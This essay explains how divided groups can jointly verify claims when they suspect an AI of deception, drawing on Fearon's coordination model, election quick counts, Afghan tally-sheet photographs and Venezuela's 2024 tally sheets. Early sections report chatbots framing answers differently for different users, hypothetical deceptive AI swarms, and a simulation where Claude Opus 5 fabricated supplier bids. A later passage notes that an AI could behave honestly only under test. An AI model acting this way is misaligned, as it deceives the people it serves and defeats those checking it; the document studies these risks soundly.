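# Shared verification infrastructure for people resisting deception by AI

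## Why divided groups need facts they can all check

Shared verification infrastructure consists of the people, records, tools and rules that let several groups check the same claim for themselves. Election monitors have used one form of it since the 1980s. Volunteers write down the counts at a sample of polling stations, so that parties that trust neither the government nor each other can compare the official result with an estimate that the government did not produce. Groups have a similar need when they suspect an AI system of deception, meaning that it causes people to hold false beliefs in pursuit of some aim, whether or not anyone instructed it to. The groups that might want to resist such a system (a trade union, an employers' association, two rival parties, a church) have different interests and often little trust in each other. They are a coalition only in the sense that they want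 to act together on this one matter.

When a broadcaster lies, all its listeners hear the same lie and can at least argue about it. An AI system talks to each user separately, so it, or whoever runs it, can give a union one account and employers another without either seeing what the other was told. Some groups will believe the false account. Others will recognize that it is false but not know what the rest believe, which gives them good reason to keep quiet.

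### Different accounts for different groups

Ordinary chatbots already do a mild version of this, though nobody planned it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues asked ten language models questions on ten contentious topics. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side that the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. A short biography describing the user as liberal or conservative also moved the answers towards the user's side. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers followed political views that the user had not declared but that it had inferred from remarks stored in its memory and custom instructions.

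A shift of stance falls short of a lie, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test how it affects users. But the facts a model presents can vary too. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared what the model Qwen-3-Max told different people about border control. Answers opened with enforcement for one group of users, whose average age was 39, and with geography for another, whose average age was 21. Both answers could be entirely accurate and still leave the two groups with different impressions of the same border.

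Somebody could do the same thing on purpose. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe sets of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, pursue a shared objective and adapt to the people they talk to. Such a swarm could tailor misleading information to each community's language and culture, producing what they call "segmented realities" that keep groups apart. It could also plant one story in many separate communities, so that each mistakes it for the majority view. Either way, a group would lose track of what the others think. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarm networks are widely deployed.

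An AI can also deceive without an operator who wants it to. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which several AI models ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year, each with the mission of making more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke cooperative agreements with its rivals. The money was invented and the trade press report is second-hand, but the false bids were a means to the profit the model had been told to pursue.

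### Fearon's model: citizens against a ruler

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), the political scientist James Fearon analyzes the coordination problem for people facing a ruler rather than an AI. He asks why a ruler would ever hold elections and leave office after losing one, given that no higher power can make her. His answer depends on what citizens know about one another.

In his model, a ruler receives a fixed sum each period, gives some of it to the citizens and keeps the rest. The citizens, who may be individuals or organised groups, then decide simultaneously whether to protest. The ruler falls if enough of them protest, but each protester bears a loss either way.

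Suppose first that everyone sees the whole division. The citizens can then sustain an agreement to protest together if the ruler shortchanges any one of them. Each joins in, even for a stranger, because failing to do so would destroy the group's reputation for resisting, and the ruler would then take everything. How much the citizens can secure depends on patience. Suppose the sum is 100 each period and everyone values the next period at 0.9 of this one. The ruler can take 100 once and lose office, or keep 10 every period, which is also worth 100 to her (10 / (1 − 0.9)). The citizens can therefore make her hand over 90 each period, provided each one's share is large enough to make protesting worthwhile.

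Public information makes joint resistance possible but does not guarantee it. Even in this favourable case, people may not protest because they do not expect anyone else to.

If each citizen instead sees only his own share, the ruler can cut one person's share to zero. He may protest, but the others don't know why, so the protest fails. The ruler can do this to every citizen. Fearon proves that if citizens respond only to their own current share, any equilibrium without protests leaves all of them with nothing. He also shows that they can escape this outcome if one person's protest alerts the others, who join in a second round, but this requires everyone to notice a lone protester. If a protest needs more than one participant to be visible, the equilibria without protests again give the citizens nothing.

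Elections give citizens the shared knowledge they lack, mainly because everybody knows when the vote is due and can see whether it took place. If the ruler cancels it, each citizen knows that all the others have seen this too, so the threat of a general protest becomes credible. If the vote goes ahead, the count shows everyone how many citizens share grievances they had kept private.

Fearon treats noisy signals as a separate problem from private ones, though accounts of this argument tend to conflate the two. He shows the problem with a single citizen who can depose the ruler alone and so has nobody to coordinate with. The citizen sees only whether times are good or bad, and bad times may be bad luck. To keep the ruler honest, he has to rebel in every bad year, including years when she did nothing wrong. With the same sum of 100 and the same patience, a one-in-ten chance of bad luck and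 a rebellion that costs 10, Fearon's formulas give the citizen an average of 81 per period if he can observe the ruler's choice and 71.9 if he cannot. Allowing him to announce "leave", with rebellion held in reserve, raises the lower figure to 72.9 because it saves the cost of fighting, but honest rulers still lose office in unlucky years.

In the AI case, an AI system or its operator takes the ruler's place, honest dealing replaces the share, and protest becomes whatever the coalition can do together, such as cancelling contracts or demanding a shutdown. The analogy is imperfect, and the differences make the coalition's position worse. In the private-share version, a shortchanged citizen at least knows what he received, whereas successful deception hides the injury from the victim. A cancelled election is also hard to conceal, but no scheduled event reveals that a chatbot gave a false answer.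 The coalition therefore has to build the public signal that an electoral calendar provides with almost no effort.

Fearon's worry about elections applies directly here. If a ruler pads the vote in a few places or gradually buys off the electoral commission, citizens are left with different impressions of whether anything happened, and they again struggle to coordinate. Monitoring organisations help if they send a clear public signal. But they can also multiply until their signals conflict, a point Fearon takes from the democracy scholar Thomas Carothers. The journal version, Fearon (2011), adds that where organisations can observe and announce how discontented the public is, a ruler may prefer committing to fair elections over facing occasional rebellions.

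### Five groups that know and do not move

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage the uncertainty can do. Five groups face a deceptive AI, and joint action succeeds only if at least four take part. When the deception is real, each group detects it with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

If we assume for now that every group that detects the deception will act, a group that has detected it needs at least three of the other four to have detected it too. The chance that all four have is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the chance that exactly three have is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, also 0.41, for a total of 0.82. The group won't act on those odds if it requires an estimated chance of success of at least 0.9, which is the sensible threshold if a failed attempt would harm it nine times as much as a successful one would benefit it. The other groups make the same calculation, so none of them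 acts.

Yet the chance that at least four of the five groups have detected the deception is 0.74. Four groups are enough to win, but even when that many know the truth, they do not act.

One cautious member is enough to cause this. Suppose four groups would settle for a 0.8 chance, but the fifth insists on 0.9. The four know the fifth will stay out, so each now needs all three of its remaining partners. The chance of getting all three is 0.8³, or 0.51, which is too low, so the four stay out as well.

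Better private detection would help. If each group detected the deception with probability 0.86, its estimate would be just above 0.9. But every group would also have to know that the others were that reliable, and the deceiver could still make joint action fail by fooling only two groups.

Suppose instead that all five groups see the same public report, know that the others see it, and know that the others know this, a condition usually called common knowledge. No group then has to guess what the rest have detected. If they agreed beforehand to act on such a report, and expect one another to keep the agreement, the obstacle that stopped them at 0.82 is gone.

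The report may still be wrong, and an error does more harm when the report is public. Suppose there is no deception and each of five groups, working alone, raises a false alarm one time in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, four or more groups will raise a false alarm together about three times in 100,000. A shared report with the same error rate would lead all five to act on a false alarm one time in twenty. The shared report therefore has to be much more reliable than the private judgements it replaces, and a deceiver who understands the arrangement will target it.

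### Checking that everyone has the same document

Before five groups can rely on a report, they need to know who issued it and that they are all reading the same one. Suppose a testing body sends them all a one-line report: "In 50 test purchases on 3 March, the system quoted a false price 41 times."

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file with a public formula. Identical files have identical fingerprints. Changing 41 to 14 in one copy gives that copy a completely different fingerprint, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches the original fingerprint. Two groups that dislike each other can read their fingerprints over the phone and learn within a minute whether they have the same text.

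The hash does not identify the author, so the testing body also signs the file. It keeps a **signing key**, which is a very large secret number, and gives everyone a matching public key. Its software combines the signing key with the file's hash to produce a **digital signature**. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that a holder of the signing key signed exactly that file. A forger cannot produce the signature without the signing key, but a thief who has copied the key can.

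An impostor could still publish a public key under the testing body's name. To guard against this, a recognised authority can issue a **certificate**, a statement that a key belongs to a given body, device or program. The five groups then no longer have to meet the testers in person, but they must all accept the authority.

A valid signature does not show that divided groups have received the same file. A dishonest testing body could give the union a signed file containing the number 41 and the employers one containing 14. Both signatures would be valid, and only comparing the files' hashes would reveal the deception. Even a genuine file does not create common knowledge by itself. If each group receives it privately and cannot tell whether the others have it, each must guess what the others know.

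### Records, truth and action

A quick count, or parallel vote tabulation (PVT), is an independent estimate of an election result, based on the counts that observers record at a random sample of polling stations. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports such work, now calls it *Process and Results Verification for Transparency (PRVT)*. The quick count serves as the model for resisting deception by AI because it gives opposed parties one finding that none of them controls. According to the election reference site ACE Project, quick counts convinced ruling parties to accept unexpected results in Chile in 1988 and Nicaragua in 1990, and convinced suspicious opposition parties that the governing party really had won in Paraguay in 1989 and Bulgaria in 1990.

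The method also shows that a record can be verified without the claim it supports being true. In an election, the record is the tally sheet, on which officials write the votes counted at one polling station. Observers can establish that a sheet is authentic and copy its figures perfectly, but the figures may still come from stuffed ballot boxes or from a campaign in which the opposition could not speak. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, warns in *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) that without wider observation a PVT "may just project the results of a flawed process", and so lend that process legitimacy. Similarly, the signature on the one-line test report proves that the testing body issued the figure of 41, but whether the figure is right depends on how the testers counted and whether they tested the system the public uses.

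Rival groups can agree on records of where a message came from, even if they disagree about everything it asserts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend something close to this approach for social media platforms, which they say should look for fake accounts and hidden coordination without judging whether the content is true. This avoids the need for a central judge of truth, which helps groups that would never agree on one. But it does not establish whether a genuine company, posting under its own name, has told the truth about its product. To check claims like that, a coalition has to examine the evidence as well as the signature.

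Groups that agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. All five groups may accept that the system misquoted prices 41 times, but the union may want it withdrawn while the employers want a discount. WFD stresses that a PVT projection is not a second set of official results. A discrepancy can prompt an appeal, an audit or a recount, but it cannot directly overturn a result, and a PVT cannot show who won when the race is closer than the margin of error. In Fearon's model, citizens avoid disputes over what to do by agreeing on a response in advance. The voting rule can be unanimity or simple majority, and on average the citizens can do equally well under either, as long as everyone knows beforehand which result obliges the ruler to leave and what they will all do if she stays. A coalition facing an AI system would have to agree on equivalent rules before the first report arrives,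 including what to do if the report is inconclusive.

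## How election monitors check an official count

Officials at each polling station count the ballots and write the totals on a tally sheet. The figures then go to a regional centre, where other officials add them to figures from elsewhere, and on to the capital for the final sum. Somebody can change a number at any point on the way, and an observer at the regional centre cannot tell whether a figure changed before it arrived. A parallel vote tabulation avoids this problem by using figures taken directly from the polling stations, before they are combined with others.

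Volunteers watch the officials count the ballots, then copy down the announced totals and send them to the monitors' own data centre. They do not recount any ballots themselves. If the voting and counting went properly but the official national result falls outside the range predicted from the sample, someone probably altered figures while the results were being added up. *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that citizen groups have checked nearly 170 elections in more than 50 countries this way. All four authors worked for NDI, which has advised many of those groups, so they have a stake in the successes they describe.

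### From the list of stations to a published range

Monitors first need a complete list of polling stations from the election authority. A station left off the list cannot enter the sample, so whoever compiles the list can prevent monitors from checking part of the vote. Monitors also need the list early because they recruit observers for particular stations. Brothers and colleagues advise starting the wider preparations six months to a year before the vote.

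The monitors then draw a random sample of stations. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* illustrates the draw with Peru's 2001 presidential election, which had 90,780 stations. A sample of 1,020 required one station in every 89. The monitors could put the list in random order and draw a number between 1 and 89 from a hat. If the number was 54, they would take the 54th station, the 143rd and every 89th after that. Many groups sort the stations by region first and sample each region in proportion to its size. In Zambia, the Christian Churches Monitoring Group took 214 of the 1,500 stations in its sample from Copperbelt province, which had 14% of the country's stations. After the draw, monitors may not swap a remote village for a convenient town, because the two may vote differently.

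The monitors keep the chosen stations secret until election day. WFD warns that disclosing them could encourage manipulation or disruption. An official who knew the sample could run a clean count at those stations and add votes everywhere else. The secret is hard to keep completely because every observer must know at least one address. *The Quick Count and Election Observation*, NDI's 2002 handbook by Estok, Nevitte and Cowan, reports that groups often send observers to many stations outside the sample as well, to deter fraud and involve more citizens. This also makes the sampled stations harder to identify. Similarly, an AI system that could tell test purchases from real ones could behave honestly in the tests and deceive people the rest of the time.

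Hundreds of observers must be trained to record the same event in the same way, so their forms use closed questions: when the station opened, whether it had ballots and indelible ink, which parties had representatives present, and whether any of them disputed the count. WFD considers it essential to hold a full rehearsal in the weeks before the vote. On election day, each observer stays in one station from before it opens until officials announce its result.

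Observers usually report by coded text message, with a phone call to the data centre as a backup. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy tells funders to ask about the backup before they support a parallel vote tabulation. Calls over the same mobile network as the texts are only a partial backup, since one outage stops both.

At the data centre, staff look for reports that cannot be right, such as a station with more votes than registered voters, and contact the observer. They also chase missing reports, which can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a sample contains 600 urban and 400 rural stations of equal size, and a candidate wins 60% of the urban vote and 40% of the rural vote. Her true share is 52%. If every urban station reports but only half the rural ones do, the average of the reports is 55%, and it would still be 55% in a sample ten times as large with the same proportion of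 rural reports missing.

Analysts can give the rural reports extra weight, but they then have to assume that villages that did not report voted like those that did. Brothers and colleagues therefore insist on reports from essentially every sampled station, and say that groups in at least 21 countries received reports from more than 98% of theirs between 2015 and 2021. In earlier guidance, NDI estimated that first-time groups retrieve only about 75% of their data within three hours, and advised monitors to sample extra stations to compensate, at least half of them in rural areas.

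When the data are clean, the analysts calculate the margin of error and release a range. In Georgia's 2018 presidential election, the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED) estimated candidate Zourabichvili's share of the vote at between 58.3% and 59.9%, with 95% confidence. This means that about 19 in 20 samples drawn this way would yield a range containing the true figure. WFD says monitors should also be prepared to disclose their analysis and the station results they collected. A party that distrusts the monitors can then at least redo the arithmetic and compare the station results with its own representatives' records.

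### How many stations are enough

NDI gives the margin of error as

ME = (s/√n)z

Here n is the number of observations and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average. A single vote is either for a candidate or not, so s cannot exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the vote is evenly split, and NDI assumes this worst case. The multiplier z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

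NDI says civic groups typically design their samples for a margin of error of half a percentage point, and it recommends 99% confidence because an error could have serious consequences. The formula then gives a sample size of (0.5 × 2.58 / 0.005)² = 66,564 votes. If every station has 300 voters and all of them vote, 222 stations are enough.

But 222 is far too few, because the monitors sample polling stations, not individual voters. People who vote in the same place tend to vote alike. If a whole village backs one candidate, the monitors learn little more from its 300 votes than from one. For this reason, WFD warns that a PVT needs a different margin calculation from an opinion poll.

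The calculation has to use the spread between stations. Suppose, for illustration, that all stations are the same size and that a candidate's share varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points. If she averages 50%, roughly two-thirds of the stations give her between 35% and 65%. For a margin of ±0.5 points, the monitors now need (0.15 × 2.58 / 0.005)² stations, or about 5,990. If the country has only 30,000 stations, the sample is a large enough share of the total that a standard correction reduces the requirement to about 4,990, which is still more than twenty times 222. A margin of ±2 points requires only about 375 stations.

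The table compares the two calculations at 99% confidence, with 300 votes per station and without the correction for the size of the country.

| Stations in the sample | Margin if each vote were drawn separately | Margin if station results spread by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | ±0.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| 375 | ±0.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1,500 | ±0.2 points | ±1.0 point |
| 5,990 | ±0.1 points | ±0.5 points |

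Brothers and colleagues put the typical sample at 500 to 1,500 stations. Even 1,500 stations give a margin of error of half a point only if station results vary by about 7.5 points or less. Sorting the stations by region before drawing the sample reduces the error, because only differences within each region then contribute to it. The Zambian group's sample of 1,500 stations had margins of error of 1.4 and 1.3 points in the 2021 presidential election, which suggests that results varied across Zambian stations by more than the 15 points assumed here.

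In its Peruvian example, NDI calculated the sample size as if it were drawing individual voters rather than whole polling stations. It set a margin of 0.32 points, worked out that this required 163,185 voters, and divided by 160 voters per station to get 1,020 stations. If a candidate's share varied across stations with a spread of 15 points, 1,020 stations would give a margin of ±1.2 points. NDI does acknowledge that the real margin is larger than the one calculated from voters alone. Low turnout widens it further, because at 70% turnout the same stations would have supplied only 114,240 votes. WFD advises against promising a particular margin in advance and recommends calculating each candidate's margin from the station results once they are in.

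Testers of an AI system can easily make the same mistake. If the 50 test purchases in the earlier example were independent, the finding of 41 false prices would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points at 99% confidence, using the cautious value of s. But if the testers made ten purchases from each of five accounts, and the system decided account by account whom to mislead, they would have closer to five independent observations than fifty.

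### The Philippines, Chile and Georgia

The first quick count tried to cover every polling station rather than a sample. In 1986 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, called a snap election, and a civic group called the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL) organised 500,000 people to collect results from all of the roughly 90,000 stations. The official election commission declared Marcos the winner with 53.6%. NAMFREL's figures, which came from most of the stations, showed that his opponent, Corazon Aquino, had won, and the Marcos regime fell. Brothers and colleagues credit NAMFREL with exposing the manipulation. Its tally was still weaker than a random sample in one respect, because the stations it missed may have differed from the rest, and no margin-of-error formula allows for that.

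Chile's Committee for Free Elections introduced the statistical sample two years later, in the plebiscite on whether to extend General Augusto Pinochet's presidency. The committee collected results from a tenth of the country's 22,000 stations and correctly forecast that Pinochet had lost. Estok and colleagues write that the forecast led a member of the ruling junta to concede defeat, and that experts believe the regime would very probably have manipulated the count otherwise. Nobody can test that claim, and NDI had helped to design the Chilean count. But it fits Fearon's model, since anyone who announced a false result would have contradicted a figure that the opposition and the rest of the junta had also seen.

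In Georgia's 2003 parliamentary election, the official results put the ruling party first. The main opposition party claimed that it had received the most votes, and ISFED's parallel vote tabulation (PVT) showed that it had. This finding could not overturn the official result by itself. The opposition called for nonviolent civil disobedience, and power changed hands in what became known as the Rose Revolution.

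Cases like these attract the most attention, but Brothers and colleagues say that PVTs have usually confirmed the official result. Move Democracy's *Citizen's Critical Role in the Year of Elections* reports both outcomes in 2023: monitors exposed fraud in Sierra Leone and helped build public confidence in the process in Guatemala.

### Results that a PVT cannot settle

Suppose a presidential candidate needs more than half the votes to avoid a runoff, and the PVT puts her between 48% and 53%. The monitors cannot tell whether there should be a runoff. In Montenegro's 2006 referendum on independence, the Center for Democratic Transition faced this situation with reports from about 200 observers. It announced that the outcome was too close to call, said it was confident in the voting and counting, and asked citizens to wait for the official figures.

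The margin also limits the fraud that monitors can detect. If it is ±2 points, they will probably miss someone moving half a point from one candidate to another while the votes are added up, and in a close race that could change the result.

A parallel vote tabulation also reproduces any fraud already in the polling station totals. Estok and colleagues cite Nigeria's 1999 presidential election, in which people stuffed ballot boxes on a massive scale. In Belarus in 2001, officials probably misstated votes as they read them out and recorded them.

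This is why observers now record how the voting went as well as its outcome. If they find serious problems at many polling stations, the monitors may decline to publish a projection. The Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network decided before the 2013 election not to publish one, because it believed that unequal voter registration, biased media and intimidation had already made a genuine result impossible. It still sent observers to a sample of stations, and they documented widespread disenfranchisement of urban voters.

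Monitors cannot run a PVT if violence closes part of the country to them, if the law prevents observers from staying through the count, or if officials mix in large numbers of absentee ballots cast elsewhere. The method is also a poor fit for an election with hundreds of separate constituencies, because each contest would need its own sample. If a constituency has only about 150 polling stations, Brothers and colleagues advise covering all of them.

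Running several PVTs can produce the conflicting signals that worried Fearon. WFD lists this among the risks, though it names no election where it happened. Even two honest counts that use the same method will differ by chance. If each has a margin of error of ±2 points, one might put a candidate at 51% and the other at 49%. Brothers and colleagues advise a group to choose another kind of observation if a credible organisation is already conducting a PVT. For a coalition, the equivalent is a single sample whose data every member can inspect, provided they all accept how the observers collected it.

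### Photographing tally sheets in Afghanistan

Monitors can detect much smaller changes by comparing each polling station's figures before and after officials add up the results. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, did this in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Polling staff posted the vote totals at each polling centre, but the official count then took about a month and passed through provincial and national centres. The researchers' field staff photographed the posted sheets at polling centres in 19 of the 34 provinces. They later compared the photographs with the figures the election commission published online.

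The figures had changed at 78% of the centres where a comparison was possible. Some of the changes may have been legitimate corrections, but such corrections should not favour well-connected candidates. Candidates with ties to the officials in charge of adding up the votes gained an average of 3.5 votes per polling station, or 13.7% of their average total there. A few votes per station could change who won a seat, because Afghan provinces elected several members each and the last winner often beat the first loser by a small margin.

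Callen and Long also tested whether people cheat less when they know that someone will check. Their experiment covered 471 polling centres. During voting on election day, staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, explaining that researchers would photograph the tally sheets and compare them with the official figures. The other 233 managers received no letter. Field staff visited all 471 centres the next day, so the difference between the two groups reflects the warning and not the photography.

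The warning reduced theft of or damage to election materials by candidates' representatives from 18.9% to 8.1%. Politically powerful candidates received about 15 votes at a polling location instead of about 21. Candidates with ties to the officials adding up the votes had enough votes to rank among the winners at 38.2% of locations, down from 49.7%. According to *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the letters did not change the vote for unconnected candidates. This makes it less likely that the letters simply discouraged people from voting.

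The direct measure of fraud is less precise. Callen and Long estimate that the letters reduced the number of votes changed for candidates connected to the provincial official in charge, while results were being added up, by 9.37 to 17.17. The range is wide because the letters affected which data were missing, so the remaining centres in the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

Having another centre within a kilometre that received a letter was associated with a further reduction of about seven votes, which suggests that the letters did not merely push cheating into nearby centres. Even so, monitors would take a risk by telling officials exactly which stations they will check, since a larger or better organised fraud could concentrate on the rest. They can avoid this by announcing the check to everyone and keeping the sample secret.

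Photographs do not help against ballot stuffing, because the posted totals already include the false votes. The comparison also requires officials to publish a figure for each polling station after they have added up the results. In Venezuela in 2024, the authorities declared a winner without publishing these figures.

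## Venezuela 2024: proving a result the authorities would not publish

On 28 July 2024, Venezuelans voted in a presidential election between the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, and Edmundo González, a last-minute stand-in for the opposition leader María Corina Machado, whom the authorities had barred from running. Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared that Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote to González's 44.2%. For twenty years the council had published the result from each voting machine after almost every election. This time it published none, so the opposition published results from the printed tally sheets its volunteers had collected from about 83% of the machines. These showed González with 67% of the vote.

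The sheets came from a campaign with an interest in the outcome. The political scientist Dorothy Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, concedes that their result was surprising. If they were genuine, González had probably won nearly 8.5 million votes nationally. That was half a million more than Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, won in 2012, before a fifth of the population emigrated. Opinion polls had predicted a landslide for González, but the same polls had overestimated the opposition in other recent elections. Kronick still concludes that the sheets almost certainly reflect real votes, because of the way Venezuela's voting machines record them.

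### Three counts that must match

A voter identifies herself with a fingerprint and picks a candidate on a touchscreen. The machine prints a paper slip showing her choice, which she checks and drops into a ballot box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's total and sends the same figures to the electoral council. Every party with a representative in the room is entitled to a copy of the sheet.

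Poll workers then draw lots to choose about half of the ballot boxes. They open these in front of the party representatives, count the slips by hand and write the totals on a paper form. The law then requires the council to publish the total for each machine.

Kronick uses the term "triple congruence" for agreement between the hand-counted slips, the printed tally sheet and the published total. If a sheet gives one candidate 300 votes and the other 200, but the council's website shows 250 each, someone changed the figures after the machine printed them. If the website matches the sheet but the slips add up to 350 and 150, the machine miscounted. A dishonest programmer could try to fool the hand count by making the machine print false slips too, but voters would see the wrong name on them.

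A campaign can be unfair even when the counts match. Comparing counts also cannot detect someone voting in another person's name, which the fingerprint check is meant to prevent.

### How the system performed before 2024

Chávez's government introduced the machines for a 2004 referendum on whether to remove him from office. Officially, 59% voted to keep him, and the published totals matched the printed sheets. His opponents claimed that the machines had been rigged. The hand count was too weak to refute them because it covered just 1% of the ballot boxes, which the council itself had chosen. If the council knew which machines would be checked, it could have left those alone and falsified the results from the rest.

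Kronick writes in her main text that this sample turned out not to be random. She is more cautious in her appendix, where she notes that the planned election-day count never took place and that people still dispute whether a second sample, counted in front of international observers three days later, was random. The slips in that second sample matched the official totals, but nobody could rule out tampering with the boxes in the meantime.

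Critics also found it suspicious that the vote to remove Chávez correlated more strongly with the number of petition signatures against him where people voted by machine (0.98) than where they voted on paper (0.6). Kronick found that the gap disappeared once she left out embassies and compared polling places of similar size (0.933 against 0.932). The statistical evidence of fraud was therefore weak, but a proper hand count would have prevented the dispute.

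The council later raised the share of boxes to be opened to about half and let poll workers choose them on the spot, for instance by drawing from a hat. In practice they probably open closer to 30%, according to a Venezuelan journalist whom Kronick consulted. Even that share makes widespread rigging hard to hide. If someone rigged 20 machines at different polling places, and each machine's box had a 30% chance of being opened, the chance that none of the 20 boxes would be opened is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. This assumes that the rigger cannot influence which boxes stay closed.

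The stronger system upheld a government victory in 2013, when Maduro beat Henrique Capriles by 50.61% to 49.12%, a margin of about 224,000 votes. Capriles alleged fraud, and the council extended the hand count from 53% of the boxes to all of them. The slips matched the machine counts except for a tiny number that voters had apparently taken home. The council also searched for people who had voted more than once, and found 245 definite and 10,726 possible duplicate fingerprints. Even if all of these were fraudulent votes for Maduro, they would account for only about 5% of his lead. Capriles never accepted the result, but many foreign governments did, and the opposition coalition later contested the 2015 legislative elections on the same machines.

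In the 2017 election for governor of Bolívar state, the totals on the electoral council's website did not match the printed sheets that opposition representatives had kept. Four years later, in Barinas state, the opposition candidate's sheets showed that he had won. The council accepted them and seemed about to declare him the winner, but the Supreme Court ruled him ineligible for office.

Euronews' *CIA-Unterlagen* (2026) reports an allegation in declassified CIA documents that Venezuelan agencies had the means in 2012 to shift at least 1.5 million votes with pre-programmed machines. The documents do not show that anyone used this capacity, and the CIA found no conclusive evidence of technical manipulation in 2013. Any such manipulation would also have had to go undetected in a hand count of roughly half the ballot boxes.

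The council had withheld machine totals twice before, after the 2017 constituent assembly election and the 2023 referendum. The opposition boycotted both votes. In 2024 it took part and prepared for the council to withhold the totals again.

### Collecting 25,000 sheets

Months before the vote, the opposition began training tens of thousands of volunteers. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes workshops where they learned that they had a legal right to stay near the machines from before the polls opened until the results were sent to the council. Some 90,000 party representatives were told not to leave without a tally sheet.

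Each sheet is a printout several feet long, with a QR code at the bottom that contains the vote totals. Representatives scanned the code with a purpose-built app, so campaign staff received the totals immediately and without typing errors. The paper then went to a local office with a scanner. When representatives did not feel safe making the journey, other volunteers collected the sheets and moved them by motorcycle, car, bicycle or boat.

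The authorities made this difficult. The council had invited the Carter Center, an American organisation, to observe the election. Its final report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, says a new rule required party representatives to be registered voters at the polling station where they served. This kept the opposition out of some new stations in government strongholds. The online system for registering representatives kept failing. On election day, officials turned some representatives away, and at some stations they refused to hand over copies.

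As a result, coverage was uneven. The opposition obtained 96.6% of the sheets in the state of Táchira but only 67.8% in Caracas and 54.2% in Amazonas.

About 24 hours after the polls closed, Machado announced that the campaign had more than 70% of the sheets. The campaign put the scans on a website where voters could enter their identity number and see the sheet from their own machine. Early on 2 August, masked men broke into the opposition's headquarters and took documents and equipment. Later that day, after threats from Maduro and his circle, the campaign released the whole collection of scans for download.

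The council's website had been offline since 29 July. A Venezuelan monitoring group counted 62 media and human rights organisations whose sites were blocked during the election period, and the government announced a temporary block on the social network X and the messaging app Signal. Anyone who had already downloaded the sheets could still share them.

### Could the missing sheets have changed the winner?

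The missing sheets were not a random sample, because officials had obstructed the opposition more in some places than in others. The 1986 Philippine count had the same weakness. In Venezuela, however, the lead was so large that votes from the missing stations could not have changed the winner.

Kronick counts 7,303,480 votes for González and 3,316,142 for Maduro on the collected sheets, a lead of 3,987,338. The remaining machines had 3,269,116 registered voters. If all of them had voted for Maduro, his total would have been 6,585,258, and González would still have won by 718,222 votes, or about five percentage points.

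The Carter Center ran the same test on a slightly smaller set, in which González had 7,156,462 votes and Maduro had 3,241,461. Even if all 3,576,544 registered voters at the missing machines had voted for Maduro, González would still have been ahead by 338,457.

A campaign can work out in advance how much it has to collect for this argument to succeed. Call the leader's margin *m*, as a share of the votes on the collected sheets, and turnout there *t*. If the sheets cover a share *c* of all registered voters, the lead is safe when

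c × m × t > 1 − c, or c > 1 / (1 + m × t)

By the Carter Center's figures, the margin was 36.7 points and turnout was 60%, so the opposition needed sheets covering about 82% of registered voters to show that the missing sheets could not change the result. It had 83%. The 70% that Machado first announced would not have been enough. In a race as close as 2013's, a campaign would need more than 98%, even with full turnout.

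MOE Colombia's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024) needs fewer sheets because it uses one of the council's own figures. MOE, a Colombian election observation group, could read 21,952 of the published images, and González led on those by 3,500,797 votes. The council's second announcement put the total vote at 12,335,883, which leaves 2,820,561 votes for the sheets MOE had not read. Maduro would lose even if all of those votes went to him. (MOE's report prints a slightly different remainder, which does not affect its conclusion.) The council's total covered only 96.87% of the sheets, so this version leaves a small gap that the other two do not.

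All three calculations assume that the collected sheets are genuine.

### Four checks of one collection, and a separate sample

*AP review* (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, 2024) reports that Associated Press journalists read the QR codes by computer and extracted results from almost 24,000 images, representing 79% of the machines. González had 6.89 million votes on these sheets alone, nearly half a million more than the council's figure for Maduro nationwide. The journalists could not verify the sheets' authenticity.

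MOE compared at least 100 images with its database and found no reading errors. After people on social media claimed that some signatures were repeated, it also checked the signatures on at least 100 sheets and found one case of similar-looking signatures, with different identity numbers beside them. The Carter Center drew a random sample of 100 stations and found that the opposition's spreadsheet matched the photographs at all of them.

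These checks establish that the opposition added up its sheets correctly. But AP, MOE, the Carter Center and Kronick all worked from the images on the opposition's website. Their agreement on the totals cannot show that those images were authentic, because forged images would also have given all four the same totals.

The Carter Center also had some evidence of its own. Its observers watched seven polling stations close, where officials did the hand count and gave party representatives their copies. The Center later examined several original paper tally sheets, printed on the council's security paper with signatures and security codes. According to CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election*, these had arrived by international mail, and the Center did not say who sent them.

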